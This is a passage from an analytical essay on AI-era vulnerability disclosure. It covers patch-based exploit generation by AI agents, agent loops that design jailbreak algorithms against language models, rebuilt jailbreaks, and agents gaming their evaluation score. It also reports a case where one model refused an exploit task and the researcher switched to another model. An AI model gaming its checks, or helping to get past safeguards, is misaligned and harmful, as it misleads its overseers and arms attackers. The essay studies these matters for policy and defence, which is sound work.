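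| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake. Copies spread after Calif deletes it |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes |

People had known of the underlying problem for about two years without finding an attack, and then three organizations found one within nine days. We would expect this if new models had suddenly made the flaw easy to find. But the three discoveries were less independent than they look, because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme and Wiz used an OpenAI model. The case also became famous partly because several groups found the same flaw, so we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

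Wiz waited four weeks for an acknowledgement, but the Foundation says the repair had been its security staff's top priority since 11 August. Both can be true, because PHP was already working on Calif's report when Wiz's arrived. The repair was slow because the flaws were in code that nearly every request uses, and the possible fixes risked breaking other software. The Foundation called the earlier delay "a structural failure" and blamed a staff shortage and a security team that could act only by consensus.

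The attempt Amazon recorded came three days before the identifiers leaked. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or heard about it from somebody under the embargo. Syed and Khan (2026) note in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that Amazon was unsure whether the early attempts worked on real systems, and that nothing shows the attackers used AI. According to the Foundation, the video then helped people develop working exploits faster. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on release day. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

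If PHP had followed the Linux rule, a description of the flaw would have been public from 11 August, 71 days before the fix. Publication might have sped up the repair, but every attacker could also have learned where to look before site owners had a patch. Other researchers found the flaw despite the embargo, and some attackers may have too. The embargo still seems to have been better than publishing at once, because the only well-documented rediscoveries were by people who reported what they found.

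### What would give a current rate

Calculating the rate of rediscovery requires the number of flaws under embargo, how long each stayed there, and when the first independent duplicate report arrived. Suppose a project kept 200 flaws secret for an average of 30 days each, and second finders reported 40 of them in that time. That is 40 rediscoveries in 6,000 flaw-days, or 0.67% a day. At that rate, others would find half of all secret flaws in about 104 days. The calculation depends equally on the flaws without duplicates, which are missing from the maintainers' accounts.

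Large projects probably have most of the data on how often people find the same flaw in their private trackers. The PHP Foundation has come fairly close to publishing its own. Between 1 July and mid-October, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 other reports, but the Foundation counts duplicates together with invalid and unreproducible reports. To be useful, the records would also have to show which tool each finder used, so that readers could separate the effect of more people searching from the effect of everyone using the same few models.

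Duplicate reports would still show only how often people who report flaws find the same ones. To estimate the rate for attackers, companies that monitor attacks could check their older logs each time an embargo ends and count how many of the newly disclosed flaws someone had already tried to exploit. This would miss careful attackers who hit only a few targets, so the result would be a minimum.

### Governments that keep flaws for themselves

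Some governments keep flaws secret for years to use them for spying or sabotage. US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the vendor through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The National Security Council oversees this process under a charter described in Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. In 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published some of the questions that officials consider, including how likely it is that somebody else will discover the flaw.

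The rediscovery rate matters far more over years than over a 90-day embargo. At RAND's estimate of 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about a quarter of the flaws in a government's stockpile within five years. At 20% a year, they would find about two thirds. If they found half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they would find 98% within six months, and the government would be leaving its own citizens exposed to attacks through nearly every flaw it held.

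In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the process, and Rapid7 has also called for an update. Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) points to an article by Melissa Hathaway on the growing tension between governments' offensive and defensive interests.

A long-term stockpile depends on old flaws, and people are now finding many more of them. Among flaws whose code Lbath and colleagues could date, finders reported severe ones at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. An agency also loses less by giving up a flaw if it can easily find replacements. Both are reasons to tell vendors about more flaws.

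The main counterargument is that disclosure helps only if flaws are scarce. If the same program has thousands more, fixing one will barely slow an attacker, and the agency will have given up a useful tool for little benefit. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign so far that the supply of old flaws was running out. But even if flaws are plentiful, it is worth disclosing the ones that other people's agents are about to find. An agency could identify many of these by running each new public model, without hints, on the software in which it holds flaws. It could then tell the vendor about whatever the model finds. The results would also show the agency how quickly the flaws in its stockpile were becoming discoverable.

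## Rebuilding an exploit from a patch, an advisory or a rumour

The three organizations that found the same PHP flaw within nine days all started from the program itself. Someone trying to rebuild a withheld exploit often has more information, such as a public advisory that describes the flaw, a patch that removes it, or a maintainer's remark that reveals roughly what is wrong. How easily an agent can rebuild the exploit depends heavily on which of these it has.

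### With a written description

In the best-known measurement, Richard Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in websites and other software (*LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). Given the public advisory for each flaw, the agent exploited 13 (87%), at a cost of about $9 per exploit. Without the advisories, it exploited one (7%). None of the other models they tested exploited any of the flaws, even with the advisories.

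In 2024, withholding the description would have stopped this agent in 12 of the 13 cases. The description helped the agent both find the flaw and exploit it. Without it, the agent identified the right flaw only a third of the time, and could exploit just one of the five it identified. But the 7% applies only while nothing else is public. The agent did not have the patches, which usually exist by the time an advisory comes out. The gap is therefore better evidence about keeping quiet before a fix than about leaving details out of the advisory afterwards.

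CyberGym, a larger benchmark, tests whether an agent can produce an input that triggers a known flaw, and varies how much information the agent gets. In the hardest version it gets only the code, and in the easiest it also gets the patch and a description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company blog post that quotes the CyberGym paper. The extra information made success about five times as likely, but the agent still failed in most runs.

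Newer models usually succeed when they have a description of the vulnerability. On the version of CyberGym that provides one, noze lists scores of 23.5% for GLM-4.7 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, both from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scored 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

How much secrecy still helps depends on how much worse models do without a description of the flaw, and that gap seems to have narrowed. In Fang's test, the description made success 13 times as likely. The best model in HoF-Bench rediscovered 65 of 95 flaws when told only that the code contained one, so descriptions could have raised its score by less than half. The comparison is rough, because AI had originally discovered all the HoF-Bench flaws, and rediscovering a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

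Until recently, models that understood a flaw could rarely exploit it. In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 hundreds of chances to turn flaws in Firefox into exploits, and it succeeded in only two cases.

Matt Suiche, a security researcher, tried a harder target that summer. Calif, one of the firms that found the PHP flaw, had described two flaws in Apple's macOS on its blog, but had not yet published the exploit that used them to take full control of a Mac with all its protections switched on. Suiche set an agent running Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to rebuild that exploit before Calif presented it at a conference. The agent, writing as Twinkle, reports in *Calif MIE, Part I* that it worked for 43 hours between 28 July and 5 August and used about 8.8 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It could read and change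 small pieces of protected memory, but it never gained full control of the machine.

Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but told it when it had reached a dead end. The agent failed to finish the exploit, partly because of bad luck. It needed a piece of information that appeared in memory only after some restarts, and the virtual machine it attacked exposed less information than a busy real Mac would have. According to the write-up, the remaining steps will need luck or a better leak but no new insight, though nobody has completed them to confirm this. This was one attempt on one unusually well-defended system, but Calif's decision to publish a description and withhold the exploit was enough to keep the exploit secret from this agent until the talk.

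### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A patch shows where the flaw was and what was wrong. If the vendor added a check, for example, the inputs that fail it are the ones that used to trigger the flaw. Anyone who has both versions can test a suspected attack, because a real one works on the old version and fails on the new one. This test is especially useful to an agent, which can try one idea after another without a person to judge the results.

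Vendors can make it harder to rebuild an exploit from a patch by describing a security fix as an ordinary improvement, holding back the test that triggers the flaw, or releasing only the compiled program, which people can't easily read. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (Brumley et al., 2008) showed that compiling the code gave little protection even then. The paper's tool produced exploits for five Microsoft programs within minutes by comparing the compiled versions before and after a patch, finding the newly added checks and calculating inputs that would fail them.

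Brumley's team counted some inputs as exploits that only crashed the program, and the method worked only when the patch added this kind of check. They worried that, because Microsoft sent its patches out gradually, the first people to receive a patch could use it to attack those still waiting.

### Exploits within hours

Language models can handle a much wider range of patches. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave six of Anthropic's models 18 security fixes from Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. For each fix, a model received the changed code, the severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not get the advisory, internet access or an example that triggers the flaw. It had three attempts to crash the old version without crashing the new one. If any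 of them worked, it had three more to turn the crash into an exploit.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This time the models had only compiled programs and Microsoft's short public advisory to work from. A successful exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
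|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws reproduced as a crash, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws exploited | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws reproduced as a crash, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows flaws exploited | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are nearly equal at reproducing a flaw, but Mythos Preview is far better at exploiting one. It is also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues had each model try 50 times to trigger a crash with each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws and Opus 4.8 on only one.

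Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Half of the 18 fixes had taken at least 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code into a release. The slowest of the eight Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Those eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. A large organization that uses Microsoft's automatic update service typically needs a week to offer a patch to 90% of its computers.

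Microsoft rates each flaw for its customers by how likely attackers are to exploit it, and it had rated 14 of the 21 "unlikely" or "less likely". Mythos Preview reproduced 13 of those 14 and fully exploited one rated "unlikely". Administrators who use the ratings to decide which patches can wait are relying on estimates of what human experts find difficult.

These tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The security fixes were already identified for the models, whereas a real attacker would have to pick them out from the ordinary improvements Mozilla mixes them with. The Firefox exploits also worked only against the JavaScript engine on its own. A real attacker would still have to get past the browser's other protections and reach victims without being noticed. These obstacles may partly explain why Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure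 to attack.

Mythos Preview failed to exploit ten of the 18 Firefox flaws, so a patch is not always enough to build an exploit. But an attacker can try several patches. If each had an independent 8-in-18 chance of yielding a working exploit, trying five would produce at least one about 95% of the time.

### Six Firefox releases and a model anyone can download

In October, the research group Epoch AI tested a complete attack on the full browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry used the open-weight GLM-5.3 against the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had only what was public on the day of release. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), its only help was an opening instruction to look for fixes that were not yet in the release.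 The model had to work out which changes were security fixes and which flaws to combine.

GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, and it succeeded against all six versions. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The summary doesn't include a success rate per attempt. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, because it also had to build a realistic test environment and run preliminary trials. A newcomer's first exploit would therefore cost more than $1,000, but someone who wanted to attack every new release would pay for the set-up only once.

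The victims already had the newest version, so installing updates promptly would not have protected them. Mozilla puts fixes into its public code before it ships them, and Epoch counts the patch gap from when the fix enters that code. In the first part of the gap, attackers can read the fix but users can't yet install it.

However, attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. GLM-5.3 rediscovered this flaw in every attempt, according to KIberblick. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder. The same method failed against Google's Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

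Mythos Preview was available only to selected organizations when Anthropic tested it in June, but anyone can run GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measures that delay. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, agrees about the danger. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found that the model can build complete exploits on its own. Epoch described its task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

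### The commit that gave away Dirty Frag

People could rebuild an exploit from a patch without AI, as the broken embargo on the Linux flaw Dirty Frag showed in May. Hyunwoo Kim reported the flaw privately to Linux's security team, while the fix went through the public code as usual. Anyone could see the change, but its description didn't mention security, so the embargo kept secret only the change's importance for security.

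Brad Spengler, a security developer who often spots such changes, posted a link to this one without comment. According to Jericho's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, a researcher known as SiCk saw the change, identified the flaw and wrote a working exploit. He published it as "Copy Fail 2" on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end. Kim then released the details and an exploit too. The embargo may have offered little protection anyway, because a second researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, had reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim.

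Jericho lists several older embargoes that failed in a similar way. One vendor quietly published fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws, assuming that nobody would recognise them. OpenBSD released its fix for KRACK, a weakness in Wi-Fi encryption, before other vendors were ready. The more organizations share a secret, the more likely one of them is to publish a fix early.

Publishing a fix without revealing its security significance works only if few people read every change and fewer recognise the important ones. SiCk worked on the Dirty Frag change after Spengler drew attention to it, but GLM-5.3 picked out Firefox's security fixes without anyone pointing to them. If an agent can read every change as it appears, an embargo is unlikely to last long when the fix is public and only its meaning is secret.

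### With a rough idea of the flaw

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes an August account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler. Maintainers of an OCaml project had shared a fix publicly for discussion, which normally takes a few days, with a release in a week or two. About ten minutes after they shared the fix, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that tested for the type of flaw it fixed. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code repositories.

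He may be right, but the timing shows only that somebody's software tested the site for a particular weakness soon after the fix appeared. The sender need not have read the fix, used AI or meant any harm. Automated scanners constantly test public websites for common weaknesses, and a researcher looking for exposed sites would have sent similar requests.

The ten minutes are more suspicious if such requests were rare before. If the site normally received one an hour at random, one would arrive within any given ten minutes about 15% of the time. If it normally received one a day, the chance would be 0.7%, and coincidence would be a poor explanation. The site's earlier logs could establish the usual rate. Logs from similar sites that don't run the OCaml software would show whether the sender was looking specifically for that software.

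Madhavapeddy also tried the search himself, which is better evidence about rumours. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports that his agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with the same rough idea could have used the flaw well before the patch was public. However, Madhavapeddy knew that the rumour was true, and as a maintainer he could probably recognise a correct answer more easily than an outsider.

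Knowing where to look can help even more than knowing what to look for. Jericho cites a test in which the security company Aisle gave small, cheap models only the pieces of code containing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight models detected the best-known flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and is much smaller than frontier models. Aisle had already done most of the search for them, but a careless remark about which file a maintainer is repairing would also narrow the search.

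Neither test shows how vague a hint can be and still help. Project Zero's early notices leave out the type of flaw and its location, so they reveal less than Madhavapeddy's agents had to work with. A subject line such as "crash when opening a shared folder" reveals more than those notices do.

Vague descriptions also make it harder for the people who install updates to decide which ones are urgent. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says GitHub used to assign a flaw's public identifier in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks, so he has to publish fixes before the identifier arrives. A company that tracks urgent updates by identifier may wait for it, even though attackers can already read the patch.

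### With no hint at all

Automatic exploit generation without any hint is also older than language models. *AEG* (Thanassis Avgerinos and colleagues, 2011) described a tool that searched a program's source code for memory errors and wrote exploits for the ones it could use. It produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, two of them for previously unreported flaws. But it could handle only a few simple kinds of error, and the programs were much smaller than a browser.

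Models can now find flaws in browsers, including the unpublished one that GLM-5.3 kept finding. OpenAI said in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user more control of the system. Because the kernel flaws were already known, those results are better evidence of how well a model can exploit flaws than of how well it finds them unaided.

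An agent given no hint will find whichever flaws are easiest for it, and these may not include the one a researcher is keeping secret. Secrecy still works against a spy who needs that particular flaw. But most attackers only want some way into the browser, and withholding the details of one flaw does little to stop them if an agent can find another for $1,000. So closing the flaw that GLM-5.3 found every time may have protected more people than hiding any single fix would have.

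## Agents that design attack algorithms against language models

Mozilla could repair the Firefox flaw that GLM-5.3 kept finding, but an attack algorithm has no single flaw to repair, so keeping the algorithm secret could in principle protect people for longer. Whether it does depends on how easily an agent could produce the same algorithm or an equally effective one. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026), released in March and later revised, comes closest to measuring this. The researchers gave agents the published algorithms for attacking language models and asked for better ones. Then they checked how much worse the agents did when they started with only one old algorithm.

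### Agents in 2025

A year earlier, agents were poor at this kind of work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested them on 75 defences meant to stop adversarial examples from fooling image classifiers. Given the paper describing a defence and the defence's code, the agent had to write a program that altered 1,000 images to make the classifier mislabel them. The defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original level.

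Of the 75 defences, 51 used ordinary research code and 24 came from a self-study course that had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. The best agent on the course exercises broke 18 of the 24 (75%), but the best on the research code broke only 11 of the 51 (21%). Much of the difficulty came from ordinary programming problems. For example, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

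Other researchers had already broken some of these defences and published their attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave the model the relevant attack paper, but its success rate did not significantly improve. Withholding those papers would therefore have made little difference to these agents.

### How the Claudini loop works

The algorithms in the Claudini study search for a short string of tokens that makes a language model produce a chosen output. They use the model's internal calculations to guide the search, which requires *white-box access*. Anyone can get this access for an open-weight model, but outsiders can't get it for a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

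Panfilov and colleagues collected 33 algorithms published between 2019 and 2026, rewrote them in one framework, and scored each using the same amount of compute. The agent starts by reading the code and scores in this library. It then proposes a variant, writes it, submits it for testing, looks at the result and repeats the process. Each variant is added to the library so the agent can build on it later. Nobody has to supervise the loop, although a person can step in if the agent gets stuck or starts to cheat.

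Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.6. In the main task, the attack had to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Forcing a model to print gibberish harms nobody. A random target also has no pattern for an algorithm to exploit, so a good score shows that the algorithm is good at searching.

The score is the *loss*, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce the chosen output. A loss of zero means that the model is certain to produce it. The reported figures appear to be averages per token, since several weak methods score about 12 on the model used for most comparisons, roughly the loss if all of its 150,000 or so tokens were equally likely. If so, a loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gives each token of the chosen output a 10% chance.

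For comparison, the team ran an ordinary tuning program, which adjusts an algorithm's numerical settings without changing how it works. It had 100 trials on each of 25 published algorithms. The agent beat the best of the tuned algorithms on its sixth attempt, and its loss eventually fell to about a tenth of theirs.

The agent's lead was much smaller on targets it had never seen. Averaged over five models, its two best algorithms had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned published method. On one of the models, Llama-2-7B, they did no better than an untuned algorithm from 2023. The agent-designed algorithms also outperformed the published ones against real safeguards.

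### With the library and without it

To test how much the agents depended on earlier research, the team ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 either with all 33 algorithms and their scores, or with internet access and only the 2023 algorithm that many of the later ones are based on. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigns to each correct token.

| Algorithm | Best loss | Chance per token |
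|---|---|---|
| Best published, untuned | 3.78 | 2% |
| Best published, tuned | 1.41 or 1.70 | 24% or 18% |
| GPT-5.5, starting from one old algorithm | 6.03 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, starting from the full library | 1.06 | 35% |
| Opus 4.6, starting from one old algorithm | 2.12 | 12% |
| Opus 4.6, starting from the full library | 0.12 | 89% |

The paper gives two figures for the best tuned method, 1.41 in its text and 1.70 in a table that names a different algorithm, but the ranking is the same with either. Both agents beat every published method when they had the library, but neither matched the best tuned method without it. Even without it, Opus 4.6 beat the untuned version of every published algorithm.

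The library clearly helped, but agents without it could still find all 33 papers online, though nobody told them to look. Opus 4.6 looked anyway, found a published technique that speeds up the search, and downloaded a small second model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the algorithm it had been given. It also spent only 4.5 minutes on each attempt, compared with 19 when it had the library, so some of its poor result may be due to less effort.

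An attacker might close much of the gap by adding one sentence to the instructions that tells the agent to search for earlier work. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of withholding a ready-made library while the papers stay public. It probably understates the effect of never publishing the papers, because the agents would then have found nothing online and the models would not have been trained on text about these attacks.

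The evidence is also thin. The comparison used one small model as the target, and each of the four agent results appears to come from a single run. No independent group seems to have repeated the library comparison, although *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) used the same kind of loop on a different task and also outperformed earlier automated methods. Both agents are out of date, and a newer model might need the library less or make better use of it.

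### What the agents came up with

The agents mostly combined parts of existing algorithms and adjusted their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stalled search moving again. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the loop was part of the reason, because an agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything, whereas a human researcher would test half-formed ideas along the way. They therefore regard the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do.

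The two best agents, Opus 4.6 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, separately arrived at the same combination of two published algorithms, and their versions differed only in a few numerical settings. Because an open-weight model also found the combination, a developer of closed models could not have prevented its discovery by refusing such requests. Both agents started from the same 33 algorithms and the same scores, so although the rediscovery looks independent, it is only weak evidence of what they would have found without that material.

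Agents don't always arrive at the same algorithm. In another part of the study, two separate runs of Opus 4.6 on the same problem produced very different algorithms that worked about equally well. An attacker could use either one, so a researcher who withholds one algorithm also has to worry about every other algorithm that does the same job, and there may be many.

The agents also gamed the score. Some of their versions used random starting points chosen because they scored well. Others started from the best answer of an earlier run, which got around the limit on computing. In one long run, about half of the agent's 189 versions relied on these two tricks. The team excluded such versions when it chose the best algorithms and tested the rest on targets the agent couldn't see. Without similar checks, an attacker would waste a lot of computing on algorithms that only appear to work.

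The cost was modest for an organization but not trivial for a hobbyist. The team's subscriptions cost $200 for Claude, $100 for GPT-5.5, and $20 for Kimi K2.6. Each run also needed five data-centre graphics processors. At 19 minutes per attempt, 100 attempts by GPT-5.5 would take about 32 hours.

### One author's silence and a whole field's

If a researcher invents a 34th algorithm by combining known parts, keeping it secret probably achieves little. An agent with the other 33 may find the same combination, as two agents did here, or a different one that works as well.

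If the field had stopped publishing after the 2023 algorithm, the agents would have had at most the poorer starting point, which in these runs raised the loss from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for GPT-5.5. The library as a whole therefore helped the agents a great deal, even if most of the papers in it added very little. Spread evenly over the other 32 algorithms, the improvement for Opus 4.6 is about 0.06 each. Every author could truthfully say that one more paper hardly matters, but the field would still build up a library that makes the agents' attacks much stronger.

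The existing algorithms surely did not all help the agents equally. The algorithm on which the two agents converged used parts of two papers, and the agents might have done noticeably worse without one of them. Panfilov and colleagues did not test this, but they could by removing one algorithm at a time and running the loop again. That would directly measure the effect of a single author withholding an algorithm. For now, the later reconstruction of quantum attack circuits that Google had withheld is a better test of that effect.

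This complicates Shevlane and Dafoe's advice that researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. Nobody can unpublish these 33 algorithms, but the advice still applies to ideas that aren't in the library yet. Agents were good at recombining old ideas and poor at having new ones, so secrecy is most likely to protect a genuinely new idea. Publishing such an idea would also help agents most, since they could combine it with everything else.

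Researchers are bad judges of their own originality, but they could use an agent to test it. They could give the agent the public library of attack algorithms as it stood before their discovery, without any hints, and see whether it designs one as good as theirs. If it does within 100 attempts, other people's agents can too. Failure is weaker evidence, because someone else may use a better model or run the agent for longer.

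A field-wide silence would also be hard to maintain, because one group that kept publishing could undo much of its effect. It would leave people who build defences with fewer attacks to test them against.

### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

Researchers sometimes publish a paper but withhold the code, hoping to stop people who can't write it themselves. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can replace the missing code. One agent reads a paper about a jailbreak and writes a plan, a second turns the plan into a program, and a third checks the program against the plan. The system is meant to keep safety tests up to date, because engineers need weeks to add each new attack by hand.

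The system rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks, taking an average of 28 minutes each. It could consult the original code for 22 of them, but the other eight had no usable code, so it worked from the papers' text alone. Its versions of those eight succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 90% in the original papers. Its versions of the 22 with code succeeded about two percentage points more often than their papers had reported.

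Those two groups contain different jailbreaks, so the team also rebuilt five jailbreaks both ways. The rebuilt jailbreaks succeeded 66.5% of the time when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The original papers had reported an average of 77.0%. The code added 5 percentage points for the simplest jailbreaks and 49 for the most complicated one, mainly by supplying small details the papers left out.

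Withholding code therefore still makes an attack less effective, especially a complicated one, but it no longer stops people who can't program from using it. The average benefit of 20 points may be too high for jailbreaks in general, because the team chose some of the five jailbreaks for beating their published results by the widest margins.

The 30 jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time on average against GPT-4o but only 29.5% against the newer GPT-5.1, so a faithful copy of a published jailbreak may not be much use against a current model. But success rates on GPT-5.1 varied widely, from zero for six of the jailbreaks to 94% for the most successful.

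### The case for releasing everything

Panfilov and colleagues released every algorithm their agents had discovered, the code for testing algorithms, and the instructions that run the loop, so anyone with the hardware can continue where they stopped. The library comparison is a good way to test several of the paper's arguments relevant to that decision.

One argument is that nobody should trust a new defence until it has survived this kind of automated attack. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences which pass a fixed set of tests fail against attacks designed specifically to break them. The comparison supports this argument, because a developer who started an agent from one old algorithm would have tested the defence against a much weaker attack and might have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

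The same library would improve an attacker's agent just as much, though, so it matters who can use the results. Developers always have white-box access to their own models, while attackers have it only when the weights are open. This gives developers of closed models an advantage, although strings found on an open model sometimes work on closed ones too. Releasing the algorithms is therefore easier to defend for closed models than for open ones, even though they work most directly on open ones.

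The paper also stresses that the agents mainly recombined public ideas. This suggests that the finished algorithms give attackers little they couldn't regenerate, and the agreement between Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 supports that. But this holds only for attackers who have the library. When the agents had to start from one old algorithm, neither came close to the same result. The team's release includes the library, so the conclusion now holds for everyone.

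Another argument is that fair comparisons between attacks need shared code and scores. Researchers often compare new attacks with old ones that nobody has tuned, which makes the new attacks look better than they are. Tuning alone reduced the best published loss from 3.78 to 1.41 or 1.70. But the team could have shared the code and scores with other researchers without giving them to everyone.

How much the release helped attackers depends on how long they would have needed to assemble the library themselves. At Jailbreak Foundry's average of 28 minutes per paper, an agent would take about 15 hours to rebuild 33 algorithms. This estimate is rough because Fang and colleagues did not attempt attacks that need white-box access, which may be harder to rebuild. But if the true figure is close to that, the release saved a determined attacker a few days at most, and the earlier decisions to publish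 each attack paper mattered more.

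## Google's withheld quantum attack circuits and their reconstruction

Google provides a real example of a single author withholding an attack algorithm, a case Panfilov and colleagues did not test. In March 2026 its researchers announced a much more efficient way to break elliptic-curve cryptography with a quantum computer. They kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had it. About two months later, a researcher in France published a comparable method, and more than 100 people working with AI agents then improved on both.

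### The attack and its cost

Elliptic-curve cryptography gives each user a secret private key and a matching public key. A bitcoin owner signs payments with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. An ordinary computer would take far too long to work out the private key from the public one, but Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, could find it on a large enough quantum computer. To run the algorithm, an attacker needs a *quantum circuit*, the exact sequence of operations the computer carries out.

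The resources needed to run a circuit depend mainly on its number of logical qubits and its number of Toffoli gates. *Logical qubits* are the circuit's memory, and each consists of hundreds of physical qubits that together correct errors. *Toffoli gates* are resource-intensive elementary operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. Researchers also multiply the two numbers. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain that every logical qubit can fail at every step, so the product determines how reliable the machine has to be. If the product is 100 billion, the chance that a logical qubit fails during any one Toffoli gate must be well below one in 100 billion.

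In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two circuits for attacking secp256k1, the curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Multiplying qubits by gates gives a little over 100 billion for each circuit, roughly a tenth of the product for the most efficient earlier design. The researchers estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a private key in about 20 minutes.

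No quantum computer can yet run the attack. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the largest have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and no one has demonstrated more than about 100 logical qubits. Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, puts the chance of a capable machine within years at more than 10% but not more than 50% (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026).

### Why Google kept the circuits secret

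The same team had earlier published in full its methods for breaking RSA, another widely used system. Gidney found the elliptic-curve improvement in about mid-2025 and meant to publish it too, but met objections that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their vulnerable cryptography in time, in which case the circuits could help attackers more than defenders.

Babbush and colleagues argue that defenders need to know how many computing resources the attack requires, but not how it works. People who overestimate those resources may put off switching to *post-quantum cryptography*, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The researchers also compare the weakness to hardware flaws, which are so hard to repair that finders often delay publication well beyond the usual few months. But an unsupported claim could damage a currency whose value depends on public confidence,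 so they wanted to prove their claim. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google had discussed the disclosure with the US government, and urge other teams to do the same.

The secrecy reminded the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson of two physicists who calculated in 1940 how much uranium a chain reaction needs, and did not publish. Aaronson reports in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that the security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him they had decades of experience with such decisions and that the answer was to publish. They have a point, because a quantum attack has a known defence, and publishing the attack may alarm people into adopting it.

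### What the proof showed and what it gave away

Most of the computation in the attack comes from *point addition*, an arithmetic step that the circuit repeats 28 times. An ordinary computer can simulate Google's circuits for this step, so the team wrote a program that runs a circuit on 9,024 inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and gates. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, so nobody can simply pick inputs that happen to work. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the program accepted some circuit within the stated limits, without revealing the circuit. It doesn't cover the rest of the attack. The team calculated the qubits and gates needed for the full attack from those needed for point addition.

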